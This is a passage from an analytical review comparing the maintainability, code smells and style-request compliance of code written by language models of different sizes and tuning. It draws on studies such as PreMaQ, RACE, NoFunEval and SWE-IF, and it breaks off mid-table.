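*PreMaQ* is mainly about predicting a program's quality before a model writes it, but it first compares four open models on 2,695 Python tasks. The tasks come from HumanEval+, MBPP+, BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench, excluding 42 BigCodeBench tasks whose reference solutions failed their tests. Correctness here is the average share of tests that a program passes, so a program that passes nine tests out of ten scores 0.9, whereas the usual pass rate would count it as a failure. The two maintainability scores below cover only correct programs.

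| Model | Share of tests passed | MI | Code Smell Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.525 | 78.24 | 4.21 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.637 | 76.10 | 3.27 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.642 | 74.05 | 3.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.820 | 66.24 | 3.87 |

MI falls with each step up in size on each of the four task sets. The smell score has no such trend. The largest model, 27B, has the best smell score of the four models on the short functions in HumanEval+ (5.99, against 4.0 to 4.2 for the others) and MBPP+, the second best on BigCodeBench, and the worst on the contest problems in LiveCodeBench (2.53, against about 3.6). Testing only one of these kinds of task could therefore give a misleading picture of how the smell score changes with model size.

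Length probably explains part of this, since longer programs tend to score lower on MI but higher on the smell score. If the 27B model simply writes longer programs, it should have a low MI and a high smell score, as it does on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. On LiveCodeBench, however, it comes last on both scores, so its contest programs also get more messages per statement. *PreMaQ* does not report the program lengths needed to determine how much each factor contributes.

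### Different models solve different tasks

Part of the fall in MI comes from how the scores are averaged. The figures for passing code appear to weight each task set by the number of programs that passed. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B solves few LiveCodeBench problems, which need long answers, so the other three sets count for more in its average. The gap between the smallest and largest models shrinks from 12.0 points to 9.6 when both are given the same task-set weights.

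The same imbalance exists within each task set:

| Task set | Tasks | Share solved by all four models | MI gap between the 6.7B and 27B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 63% | 5.6 |
| MBPP+ | 378 | 40% | 5.3 |
| BigCodeBench | 1,098 | 29% | 7.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,055 | 12% | 14.1 |

The gap is widest where the models' solved tasks overlap least. On LiveCodeBench, 378 problems were each solved by only one model, probably the 27B model in most cases, given the pass figures. Its average there includes many long answers to problems that the smaller models did not solve.

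Even allowing for this objection, a smaller fall remains. Scoring all programs, right and wrong, compares the models on the same tasks, and on HumanEval+ the 27B model's MI is still 5.1 points below the 6.7B model's. Most programs on that set pass, so failing code can't account for much of the difference. The 27B model's answers to simple tasks are probably longer, perhaps by about half. MI can't show whether the extra lines handle edge cases or just do the same thing in more code.

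Even then, size may not be the cause. Each larger model was also released later than the one before it. The two smaller models specialise in code, while the two larger ones are general-purpose. The 27B model also has a different architecture from the other three. Any of these differences could change how much code a model writes.

### Choosing between correct answers

Two or more of the models solved 1,534 of the tasks, or 57%. On those tasks, the best and worst correct answers differed by an average of 8.49 points on MI and 2.83 on the smell score. Programs that pass the tests can therefore vary a lot in maintainability. But these figures overstate the differences between models, because the best and worst answers would differ even if the models were equally good on average, just as four answers from a single model would.

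A BigCodeBench task about dates and time zones shows what such a gap can look like. Three models passed every test. The largest, a 27B model, used the time-zone library in the standard way, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote a branch that could never run. The largest model wrote the better program on this task, regardless of the averages.

The researchers then tried to predict which model would write the best answer to each task. As a model processes a prompt, before it writes any code, each of its layers computes a set of numbers called activations. The researchers trained small neural networks to estimate the two scores from these activations. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement, averaged 0.57 for code smells and 0.65 for MI, but only 0.32 for correctness.

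To test whether the predictions were useful, the researchers took the 1,534 tasks with at least two correct answers and picked one answer for each. They judged the choices by the harmonic mean of MI and the smell score. On the scale below, choosing at random scores 0% and always choosing the highest-scoring answer scores 100%.

| How to choose | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| Prefer the model with the best overall average | 17.2% |
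| Predict from the text of the prompt | 49.6% |
| Predict from the models' activations | 59.5% |
| Combine both predictions | 60.7% |

The 17.2% is the most relevant figure for model size. Even preferring the model with the best average, which nobody could know in advance, captures little of the possible improvement. Always choosing the largest model, or the smallest, would probably not do much better. The model that writes the highest-scoring answer varies a lot from task to task.

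This is less useful to a programmer than it may seem. The researchers assumed that the correct answers were already known and did not test predicting correctness and quality together. MI also depends so heavily on length that predicting it partly means predicting how long the answer will be.

### Seventy-three models on contest problems

*Beyond Functional Correctness* compares many more models but has less control over how they differ. The researchers ran Pylint, Radon and SonarQube on 65,663 Python programs from 73 models. The programs came from LiveCodeBench, which publishes ten from each model for each problem, and the researchers used the first of each ten. The strongest models date from 2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

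Across all the programs, models with higher pass rates wrote longer code with more comments and often more branching. Pylint reported more convention and refactoring messages for their code but generally fewer errors. When individual programs are compared instead of models, correct code looks better. Programs that passed had a higher average MI and fewer SonarQube maintainability issues than those that failed, although they were longer. One likely reason for the higher MI is that passing programs also had more comments, which raise Radon's version of MI.

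The study repeats its comparisons on passing programs alone, and this matters most for weaker models. On hard problems, Mistral-Large averaged 7.96 Pylint messages per program, the fewest of the ten leading models the paper profiles, one from each developer. Among programs that passed, its average rose to 10.23, o3 had fewer, and Mistral-Large's MI fell from 64.98 to 52.23. Many of its failed programs were probably short because they were incomplete, which made its code look cleaner than it was. Weaker models also pass fewer hard problems, so their averages on passing programs are less stable.

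The table gives figures for six of the ten models, again for passing programs on hard problems. "Code lines" excludes comments and blank lines.

| Model | MI | Code lines | Comment lines per 100 code lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Pylint messages per program | Pylint messages per 100 code lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.0 | 27.3 | 23.5 | 7.1 | 12.4 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7 | 38.7 | 44.7 | 12.9 | 16.0 | 41.2 |
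| o3 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 32.5 | 13.5 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.8 | 41.1 | 9.4 | 14.5 | 13.9 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.7 | 42.1 | 0.1 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 31.8 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 40.1 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 15.0 | 34.3 |

Most of the 35-point gap in MI between Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 comes from comments. Under Radon's formula, the difference in the models' average comment rates accounts for roughly 23 points, the difference in length for about four and the difference in branching for about one. The three models that write almost no comments, DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-4.0-32B and Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, have the lowest MI scores of the ten models.

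Claude Opus 4's passing programs have about a third fewer lines than DeepSeek-R1's and less than half the cyclomatic complexity. The difference in length is just as large when failed programs are included (30.2 lines for Claude, 47.8 for DeepSeek-R1), so it seems to reflect how the two models write rather than Claude having solved an easier selection of the hard problems.

Claude Opus 4 has slightly fewer Pylint messages per program than the other model in this pair, but many more per 100 lines because its programs are shorter. Most of the excess messages are about conventions, where Claude has 38.8 per 100 lines and the other model has 26.2. Claude has fewer refactoring messages, which concern structure, at 2.4 against 4.0. Shorter programs with fewer branches and structural problems probably matter more to somebody changing the code than breaches of naming and layout rules.

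Counting warnings per line also helps to identify a model's habits. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B's passing programs contain between 83 and 95 Pylint warnings per 100 lines at every level of difficulty, while most other models' programs contain fewer than ten. These rates already account for length, so longer programs can't explain the difference. A rate of nearly one warning per line suggests a single formatting habit, such as unusual indentation, rather than dozens of separate faults. An automatic formatter might remove most of the warnings without making the program's structure any easier to follow.

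The study provides little direct evidence about size, because it mostly relates code quality to correctness and several of the leading models have no published parameter count. But code from EXAONE-4.0-32B and DeepSeek-R1 has almost the same MI and similar length and branching, although DeepSeek-R1 has about twenty times as many total parameters.

### Simple functions give a different answer

When the researchers repeated their analysis on HumanEval with 29 of the models, correctness and cleaner code went together more often. Models that solved more tasks tended to write code with a higher MI, fewer SonarQube maintainability issues and fewer Pylint messages, especially warnings and errors. Stronger and larger models also showed less of a tendency to write much longer code.

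The type of task may explain the change. Hard contest problems often need several steps and special cases, so a model that solves one has to write more. Most HumanEval tasks need only a few lines, so a model can solve one without writing much. Kadam cites an older comparison that also points to difficulty. In it, Java code from four models had more smells than professionally written solutions, and the gap grew as the tasks became more complex.

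Two less flattering explanations could account for the HumanEval result. The paper gives no separate figures for passing HumanEval programs, so many of the warnings and errors may come from broken code written by weaker models. Kadam also considers HumanEval+ likely to be contaminated, so stronger models may be reproducing tidy published solutions from memory more accurately than weaker ones.

The result also appears to conflict with *PreMaQ*, in which MI fell on HumanEval+ as models became larger and more correct. But only the HumanEval repeat used a version of MI that counts comments. If stronger models write somewhat longer functions and comment them more, their scores could rise on that version and fall on the other. The disagreement could also be due to chance, since one side of the comparison has only four models.

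### Results for 2026 models

Static-analysis comparisons of the newest models are scarce. In the main one, by Kadam, stronger models wrote cleaner code by default. This suggests the opposite of what *PreMaQ* found, and Kadam's comparison includes models well above that study's 27B limit.

The choice of measure may explain some of the disagreement. Kadam's experiments use counts of analyser issues, complexity and language models' judgments, rather than relying on MI. A model that writes longer but tidier code could do well on issue counts and badly on MI, much as the 27B model does on HumanEval+. Kadam also warns that language-model judges can be biased by the length of what they read, which may affect readability scores.

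Sonar, which makes SonarQube, has published less encouraging results. Kadam reports that Sonar's researchers found no direct link between how often a model passes the tests and how many issues its correct programs contain. In a separate analysis of Java assignments, Sonar found that a newer model had a higher pass rate but more severe bugs. The first result is useful because it excludes failed programs, but Sonar has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells tools for finding such issues. Kadam treats both results as industry literature with weaker methods than academic studies.

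These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because a total issue count includes many minor issues and can stay level while the structure of the code improves. None of the results isolates the effect of model size.

### One family at several sizes

A clean test of model size would use several models from one family, with the same training data and methods, and score only the tasks that all of them solve. It would run each model several times on each task, so that one unusual program doesn't skew the result, and report length and comments separately from MI. No published study seems to meet all these conditions. Two come fairly close, but both include programs that fail their tests.

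*Is Quantization a Deal-breaker?* (Afrin, Xu and Mastropaolo, 2025) examines whether compressing a model harms the code it writes. Quantization saves memory by storing each parameter with less precision, in this case 4 bits instead of 16. The paper covers instruct models from two families, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, at three sizes each. Its results for the uncompressed models therefore also allow a comparison of sizes, although the models are now old.

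The table shows how many code smells SonarCloud, an online version of SonarQube, found in all the answers to 161 HumanEval tasks in Python.

| Model | Tasks solved | Code smells | Total lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 30% | 47 | 1,078 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 35% | 29 | 1,130 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41% | 25 | 1,134 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 56% | 19 | 1,242 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 69% | 18 | 1,240 |
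| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 64% | 17 | 1,110 |

Afrin and colleagues conclude that larger models generally have fewer quality issues. The counts fall in both families, but most of the drop is between the two smaller CodeLlama models. The 7B model failed 70% of the tasks, and Pylint found 36 errors in its code, compared with 7 for the 13B model. Much of the improvement may therefore come from having fewer broken programs. In the DeepSeek-Coder family, a 25-fold increase in size removed only two smells. The largest model in that family also wrote the least code, whereas the low MI of the 27B model in *PreMaQ* suggests that it wrote longer answers.

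Their other results give even less reason to expect a steady effect. On 42 more Python tasks, as model size increased, the number of smells went from 35 to 26 to 30 for CodeLlama and from 23 to 26 to 23 for DeepSeek-Coder. For Java, they say that larger models tend to produce more design issues, but the counts they report barely change. On HumanEval, the counts were 445, 464 and 441 for CodeLlama, and 431, 431 and 433 for DeepSeek-Coder.

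Random variation could easily hide or produce differences this small. Compressing the largest DeepSeek-Coder model raised its number of smells on the 161 HumanEval tasks from 17 to 29, a much bigger change than any step between model sizes in that family. Afrin and colleagues checked for random variation by generating ten answers per task and found no significant variation in quality between runs, but they did this only for the smallest models and on one of their two task sets.

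Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, used many more answers. They chose 200 problems from the contest site Codeforces, 50 at each of four levels of difficulty, and had each model answer every problem 32 times. Four of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Their average results in Python were:

| Qwen3 model | MI | Comment rate | Lines of code | Cyclomatic complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
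| 4B | 66.6 | 14.8% | 25.3 | 5.4 |
| 8B | 62.9 | 6.6% | 23.2 | 4.6 |
| 14B | 64.5 | 9.6% | 27.7 | 5.7 |
| 32B | 61.6 | 4.8% | 26.9 | 4.7 |

Most of the five-point drop in MI from the 4B model to the 32B model appears to come from differences in commenting. The four models rank in the same order on MI as on comments, and the reported scores appear to include MI's bonus for commenting. Without that bonus, the averages for length, vocabulary and branching imply scores between about 52 and 54 for all four models, with the 32B model only one point below the 4B model. In C and C++, where comments were rarer, the four MI scores were within two points of each other and followed no trend.

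The prompt may have caused the fall in comments. Xu and colleagues told the models to return "only the code without any explanations", which a model could take to rule out comments. Larger models often follow instructions more closely, so they may have lost points on MI for following the prompt.

Differences between families were larger. Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Google's Gemma-3-27B are similar in size, but their average MI scores in Python were 61.6, 57.8 and 52.7. That nine-point range is nearly twice the difference between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models. Comments also affect these scores, but they are part of a model's style, which evidently depends on more than the number of parameters.

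The main weakness of this comparison is that Xu and colleagues scored programs whether or not they solved the problem, so the smaller models' averages probably include more wrong answers. Since there are 32 answers per problem from each model size, it would be fairly simple to run the tests, keep the problems that all four Qwen3 models solved at least once, and compare only the passing programs.

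## Following explicit requests for readable, modular or maintainable code

Most of the code compared so far shows how models write by default. A model that writes messy code by default may still write tidy code when a programmer asks for short functions, a naming style or code that is easy to change. Two benchmarks from 2024, RACE and NoFunEval, measure how well models meet such requests. Larger models usually do better on both, but in RACE their code does not get a higher Maintainability Index.

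### What RACE asks for

Zheng and colleagues built RACE (readability, maintainability, correctness and efficiency) by adding requests to existing Python tasks, then tested 28 models on it. On HumanEval+ tasks, the request may be for camelCase or snake_case names, a docstring in every function, a comment on every line, or code within a length limit. The length limits range from 79 characters per line and 40 lines per function to 60 characters and 20 lines. On LeetCode problems, the request may be for a solution with one, two or three functions, or one within a stated time or memory complexity.

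Simple scripts check most of these requests. A program earns credit only if it passes its tests and follows the request, so a correct program in snake_case gets no credit if the request was for camelCase. RACE scores the complexity requests on a sliding scale instead.

In each of RACE's maintainability tasks, a model completes one of the 100 classes in ClassEval and is instructed to ensure "good maintainability", explained as how easy the code is to support and change. RACE then calculates the maintainability index (MI) of the result, using a version that counts comments. It sets no pass mark, and the average appears to include classes that fail their tests. RACE doesn't report MI for the same tasks without the instruction, so its results can't show whether the instruction made any difference.

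### Compliance rises with size, but MI does not

The table covers three families of instruct models at different sizes, plus the models with the lowest and highest MI. Accuracy is the average pass rate on four task sets with no extra request. The next four columns show the percentage of programs that were both correct and compliant.

| Model | Accuracy | Naming | Length | Comments | Number of functions | MI |
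|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 23.9 | 17.8 | 23.4 | 22.2 | 7.2 | 71.8 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 24.4 | 22.9 | 23.6 | 29.0 | 7.6 | 82.1 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 26.0 | 21.9 | 17.5 | 10.7 | 8.5 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 39.2 | 45.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 | 8.2 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 44.7 | 59.0 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 11.3 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.6 | 44.3 | 23.6 | 40.0 | 8.1 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 44.4 | 66.0 | 47.8 | 54.2 | 25.2 | 79.8 |
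| o1-mini | 70.1 | 80.7 | 47.5 | 77.7 | 66.1 | 64.4 |
| CodeLlama-34B-Python | 19.2 | 18.8 | 26.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 | 85.3 |

The larger DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 3 models beat the smaller ones on all four kinds of request, but CodeLlama's 34B model does worse than its 7B model on length and comments. The most capable models do best on the number of functions, where OpenAI's o1-mini scores 66% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60%, while no other model gets above 41%.

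MI shows no such pattern. It falls by 3.6 points between the two DeepSeek-Coder models, stays the same for Llama 3, and for CodeLlama rises by ten points and then falls by nine.

The last two rows show that MI can be misleading here. o1-mini has the highest accuracy of the 28 models and the lowest MI, while CodeLlama-34B-Python has the lowest accuracy and the highest MI. Only two of the 100 classes that CodeLlama-34B-Python wrote for the maintainability test passed, so its high MI may come largely from short, unfinished code. o1-mini's MI may be low simply because its code is long. When the prompt set a length limit, only 62% of its correct programs kept to it, compared with 84% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 93% for Qwen2.5-72B.

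The correlation between accuracy and MI across the 28 models is −0.45, calculated here from the published averages. It weakens to −0.30 when o1-mini is excluded and to −0.20 when CodeLlama-34B-Python is also excluded, so these two unusual models account for more than half of the relationship. The remaining correlation is too weak to suggest that more accurate models write less maintainable code, especially as the averages include so many broken classes. It also does not support the view that maintainability rises with capability.

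### Better compliance or just more correct code?

Because RACE gives credit only for correct programs, a model can raise its score by solving more tasks, even if it is no better at following requests. Dividing each score by the pass rate under the same request gives a correct-only comparison, the percentage of correct programs that complied:

| Model | Naming | Length | Comments | Number of functions |
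|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 57 | 74 | 74 | 66 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 61 | 67 | 81 | 58 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 60 | 49 | 29 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 70 | 76 | 82 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 91 | 82 | 81 | 41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 97 | 82 | 83 | 42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97 | 85 | 84 | 79 |

Most of the improvement with size disappears after accounting for correctness. Llama 3 70B scores 22 points higher than the 8B model on naming only because it solves more tasks. The two large improvements that remain are DeepSeek-Coder's on naming and Llama 3's on the number of functions. RACE therefore provides stronger evidence that larger models write more code that is both correct and compliant, and weaker evidence that they follow requests more closely.

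In the naming results, models also comply less often when the requested style differs from the one they usually use. When asked for snake_case, which is normal in Python, nearly every model complies more than 90% of the time. When asked to use camelCase for both functions and variables, the CodeLlama instruct models comply less than 5% of the time at every size, while DeepSeek-Coder's compliance rises from 26% at 6.7B to 73% at 33B. A high snake_case score is weak evidence that a model follows instructions, since it would probably have used snake_case anyway.

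Zheng and colleagues found a correlation above 0.85 between models' readability and correctness scores, and concluded that readability is a critical indicator of overall quality. But only correct programs get credit for readability, so some of this correlation is inevitable.

Code can also follow a request without being good. Pylint's default settings would flag a Python program that used camelCase as requested. A comment on every line satisfies RACE and raises MI, but many programmers would find it a nuisance.

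### Combined requests and memorised answers

Code in real projects has to meet several requirements at once. Zheng and colleagues combined two to five requests on LeetCode problems and counted a program only if it was correct and met all of them. Scores fell with each added request, and almost every model scored close to zero with five.

The low scores on five combined requests show that these models were unreliable with several requirements, but not that adding requests confused them. If a model met each of five requests 80% of the time, independently, it would meet all five only 33% of the time. If it also solved only half the problems, its score would be about 16%. The combination of five also always includes the request for a set number of functions, and 22 of the 28 models scored below 25% on that request alone.

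Another RACE experiment separates correctness from compliance more directly. Zheng and colleagues gave basic instruction tuning to StarCoderBase-7B, whose developers had kept HumanEval and MBPP out of its training data. They then trained one copy on the answers to RACE's four underlying task sets and another on the same number of ordinary instruction-response pairs.

After ten passes through the data, the copy trained on the answers solved 97.6% of HumanEval+, compared with 22.6% for the other copy. On LeetCode, the figures were 97.8% and 7.2%. But its compliance with requests for comments fell from 47% to 2.4% after a single pass. Its compliance with requests about naming and length also fell sharply, then partly recovered.

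The experiment shows that training can raise a model's pass rate while making it worse at following instructions. Contamination may not be the only cause. The comparison copy trained on varied requests and responses, which would help preserve its ability to follow instructions, so training on a narrow set of uncontaminated solutions might have caused a similar loss. RACE is also less resistant to contamination than Zheng and colleagues suggest. The contaminated copy scored 43.8 overall on RACE, compared with 19.1 for the other copy, because memorised answers still earn credit when they happen to meet the request.

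### Editing existing code

*NoFunEval* (Singhal, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) tested 27 models on improving existing code. Its maintainability part has 145 files from public repositories, each with at least one problem flagged by the static analysis tool CodeQL. The basic prompt names the warning and instructs the model to rewrite the file to avoid it.

If CodeQL still reports the problem, the model scores zero. Otherwise it scores up to 100, depending on how closely its edit resembles a hand-written reference. The similarity measure stops a model from getting full marks by deleting the flagged lines, but it also penalises a good solution that differs from the reference.

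Some of the flagged problems are close to ordinary bugs. In one example, a program reads the first line of each file without handling empty files, and the fix is to catch the error and skip the file.

Singhal and colleagues tried four prompts for each model. The table gives the maintainability scores from the worst and best prompts, and the percentage of bugs fixed in HumanEvalFix, a set of short functions with deliberately added errors.

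| Model | Maintainability, base | Maintainability, instruct | Bugs fixed, base | Bugs fixed, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 2.7–6.6 | 4.8–12.3 | 30.0 | 20.6 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 3.7–7.2 | 5.5–13.7 | 33.1 | 30.5 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 7.8–15.8 | 9.7–23.4 | 55.9 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 1.2–3.3 | 3.7–8.6 | 16.4 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 5.1–12.5 | 16.1–29.7 | 45.4 | 73.3 |
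| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 10.6–19.7 | 18.7–32.2 | 61.6 | 81.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.6–8.6 | 4.6–8.0 | 28.3 | 10.9 |

Both maintainability scores rise with model size in each family, for base and instruct models. The difference is even bigger for Llama 3's instruct models, with a best score of 11.7 at 8B and 44.4 at 70B. GPT-4 has the highest score, 51.1, and fixes 90.2% of the bugs. The maintainability scores aren't comparable with the bug-fixing ones, because they measure resemblance to a particular edit, while the bug-fixing scores count passing programs.

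The effects of instruction tuning are easier to compare, because each tuned model has its own base version as a baseline. All three CodeLlama models made better maintainability edits after tuning but were worse at fixing bugs. DeepSeek-Coder improved at both, while Mistral did about as well on maintainability and fixed far fewer bugs. Tuning can therefore improve a model's response to quality requests while reducing correctness. Some of the gains may come from the prompts, which present the task as an instruction and so favour instruct models.

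The most successful prompt usually included expert hints, which Singhal and colleagues wrote by hand for each problem. The hints suggested relevant programming concepts, libraries or parts of the code to change without revealing the edit. They raised GPT-4's maintainability score from 33.2 with the basic prompt to 51.1. The score rose from 18.7 to 32.2 for the 33B DeepSeek-Coder instruct model and from 10.6 to 19.7 for its base version.

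These gains suggest that models often failed because they did not know what change to make, rather than because they couldn't make it. But hints also steer a model towards the particular edit that scores well, so they probably raise the score more than they improve the code.

In another test, models had to pick the more maintainable of two versions of each file, the original and an improved one. A model had to answer correctly with the files in both orders. Random guessing would score 25%, while always choosing the first file would score zero. The average was 8.4%, so many models were probably responding to the order. GPT-4 scored 63.4%, far ahead of the rest. Larger models didn't always do better. DeepSeek-Coder's 6.7B instruct model scored 13.1% and its 33B model 7.6%.

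### Newer models and longer lists of requests

Models released in 2025 and 2026 meet individual requests more often than most of the models in RACE, but they still have trouble meeting several together. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus. It added five requests from a list of 30 to each task in BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench, such as keeping lines under 79 characters, limiting the number of branches in a function or using a particular docstring format. A fixed program checks whether the code meets each request, so no model has to judge the result.

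The table gives BigCodeBench results with all the requests in a single prompt. The compliance columns include programs that fail their tests.

| Model | Pass rate with no extra request | Met a single request | Met all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.0% | 66.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.7% | 68.4% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 47.6% | 76.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 48.9% | 84.0% | 31.9% |
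| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.0% | 78.2% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.5% | 81.4% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 49.4% | 71.4% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 82.9% | 34.4% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 51.1% | 88.8% | 46.8% |

Larger models follow the requests better in the Qwen 3 and GPT-4.1 pairs, but size makes almost no difference for Gemma 3. Pass rates are a poor guide to how well a model follows the requests. Qwen2.5-Coder passes slightly more tasks than GPT-5 but meets all five requests about a third as often. This fits Zheng and colleagues' argument that a model needs good general instruction-following as well as coding ability.

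The rates for meeting all five requests are again low mostly because failures on individual requests compound. With five requests in the prompt, Claude 4 Opus met each one 85.6% of the time on average, only slightly less often than when there was one. If its failures were independent, it would meet all five 46% of the time, which is almost exactly the observed rate. Zhong and colleagues also left out requests that were easy for an earlier model, so compliance with everyday requests is probably higher than these figures suggest.

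Requests about style can make code less correct. Averaged over the models, putting five requests in one prompt reduced the BigCodeBench pass rate by about 6% of its original value. Making the requests one at a time, with the model revising its code after each, reduced the pass rate by about 9% but improved compliance. Claude 4 Opus was an exception, solving slightly more tasks with five requests in the prompt than with none.

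Users seem to care whether models follow such requests. Zhong and colleagues compared their results with ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote between models' answers. On BigCodeBench, compliance with the requests predicted the models' LMArena ranking better than the pass rate did, and combining the two predicted it best. On contest problems, the pass rate was the better single predictor.

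*IFEvalCode* (2025) also finds that requirements on style, naming and performance are the hardest for models to follow, partly because they often conflict with what a model would write by default. *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that smaller open models struggle most when several constraints apply at once.

*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to coding agents working through a series of requests. Each of the 100 projects has about seven rounds, each with an average of 13 constraints. The constraints cover naming, nesting and programming style, but also matters such as file encoding and the order in which the agent works. Of the 11 models tested, GLM-5.2 did best, meeting 80.4% of the constraints. It met every constraint in only 12.7% of rounds, and the weakest model, Qwen3.5-27B, did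 so in 1.1%.

Models had more trouble meeting all the constraints than all the functional requirements. The finished projects had about 16 functional requirements each, and Claude Opus 4.6 met all of them in 37% of projects. It met all the constraints in only 8.7% of rounds, although there were slightly fewer to meet. Naming, programming style and numerical limits were among the constraints that models most often broke. Compliance also fell as sessions went on, from 82% in the first two rounds to 58% in the last two for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wen and colleagues found that models followed constraints better when they were in a project's policy file than when they came from the user's messages.

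Stronger models have appeared since both of these comparisons, so the scores may understate what the best models can do in late 2026.

### Asking for good code in general

Most of these requests specify exactly what the code should look like. General requests for better code have had less encouraging results. When RACE prompted models for good maintainability, 17 of the 28 models solved fewer ClassEval tasks and nine solved more. Most changes were only a few tasks out of 100, but three of the strongest models had much larger falls. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 42 to 32, GPT-4o-mini from 37 to 27 and o1-mini from 36 to 25.

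In 2026, Kadam found little benefit from asking models for higher-quality code. With one attempt per task, adding quality instructions to the prompt increased the number of maintainability issues that static analysis found in code from all four models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5. The code's complexity and its ratings from language-model judges barely changed. The number of issues may have risen partly because the models wrote more code. Kadam also scored programs that failed their tests, so changes in correctness could have affected the results.

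More specific guidance may work better. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) finds that when a prompt contains little beyond the task, adding a description of the desired style or a list of constraints is associated with more readable code. The association is modest, and the paper describes prompt wording as only a light influence on readability. In prompts that are otherwise complete, the function signature matters most.

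## Instruction tuning and completion versus chat prompts

Most comparisons of base and instruct models change both the tuning and the prompt, so either could explain a difference in the code the models write.

### Four combinations of model and prompt

Separating the two effects takes four tests:

| | Completion-style prompt | Chat-style prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The usual test of a base model | Almost never tested |
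| Instruct model | Tested occasionally | The usual test of an instruct model |

Comparing a base model with an instruct model on the same completion-style prompt shows the effect of instruction tuning. Running the instruct model on a chat-style prompt as well shows the effect of prompt format. Finding out whether format matters as much before tuning as after it would also require results for the base model on chat-style prompts.

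Chang and colleagues report pass rates for three of the four combinations of model type and prompt style. They left out the base model on chat-style prompts because those tests use a template that only instruct models learn. There is much less evidence on maintainability because most researchers who measure readability or code smells test only instruct models and prompt them only with requests.

### Completing code and filling gaps

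Chang and colleagues compared the official base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-Coder at four sizes and DeepSeek-Coder at three, from 1.3B to 33B. In the completion tasks, the model received a function header and a description and wrote the body. In the gap-filling tasks, it received the code before and after a missing piece, with special markers showing where the gap was. SAFIM, the largest gap-filling set, has 17,720 tasks in four programming languages.

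The table shows the percentage of tasks that each Qwen model solved before and after tuning.

| Size | Completion: BigCodeBench | Completion: ClassEval | Gaps: SAFIM | Gaps: ClassEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 26.2 → 29.6 | 37.9 → 48.7 | 39.6 → 40.2 | 74.9 → 67.4 |
| 7B | 39.7 → 46.5 | 35.9 → 58.3 | 48.0 → 46.4 | 79.9 → 74.9 |
| 14B | 51.8 → 57.5 | 36.1 → 63.6 | 62.9 → 55.3 | 82.5 → 78.8 |
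| 32B | 54.6 → 59.9 | 54.8 → 59.6 | 69.7 → 57.4 | 84.2 → 80.1 |

Tuning improved completion at every size but usually made gap-filling worse, even in larger models. On SAFIM, it raised the score by 0.6 points at 1.5B and lowered it by 12.3 at 32B. On the ClassEval gaps, the larger models lost less, but that test accepts only a line identical to the original. A tuned model that wrote an equivalent line in a different style would fail, so part of the loss there may come from a change of style.

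Chang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the decline. Tuning may not teach a model to keep using the gap markers it learned earlier, and further training can overwrite older abilities. The completion tasks also contain written descriptions, which instruct models have practised using.

The DeepSeek results are harder to interpret because some of them conflict. On gap-filling tasks made from HumanEval, the 1.3B model's score falls from 62.0% to 24.1% after tuning, yet in a task-by-task comparison in the same paper, the tuned model solves more tasks. On SAFIM the two analyses agree, and the losses are large, with the 33B model falling from 64.3% to 11.0%.

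### Surplus text and surplus code

The model solved 64% of the tasks before tuning, so its failures afterward probably don't mean it lost the ability to program. Two of the researchers sorted samples of 50 failed answers by cause. Some answers contained extra code, such as an unrequested second function. Others mixed explanation into the code or printed special markers. The rest had the wrong logic or were incomplete.

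On SAFIM, surplus code accounted for 10% of the 6.7B DeepSeek model's failures before instruction tuning and 58% after. The tuned model also failed far more often, so surplus-code failures rose from roughly 4% of all tasks to 44%, enough to explain the whole 37-point fall in its score. Failures from wrong or incomplete logic fell slightly, from about 36% of tasks to 32%.

Surplus output also explains much of what happened to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B when it completed ClassEval methods. These estimates combine its pass rates with the sampled failures:

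| Outcome, as a share of all tasks | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
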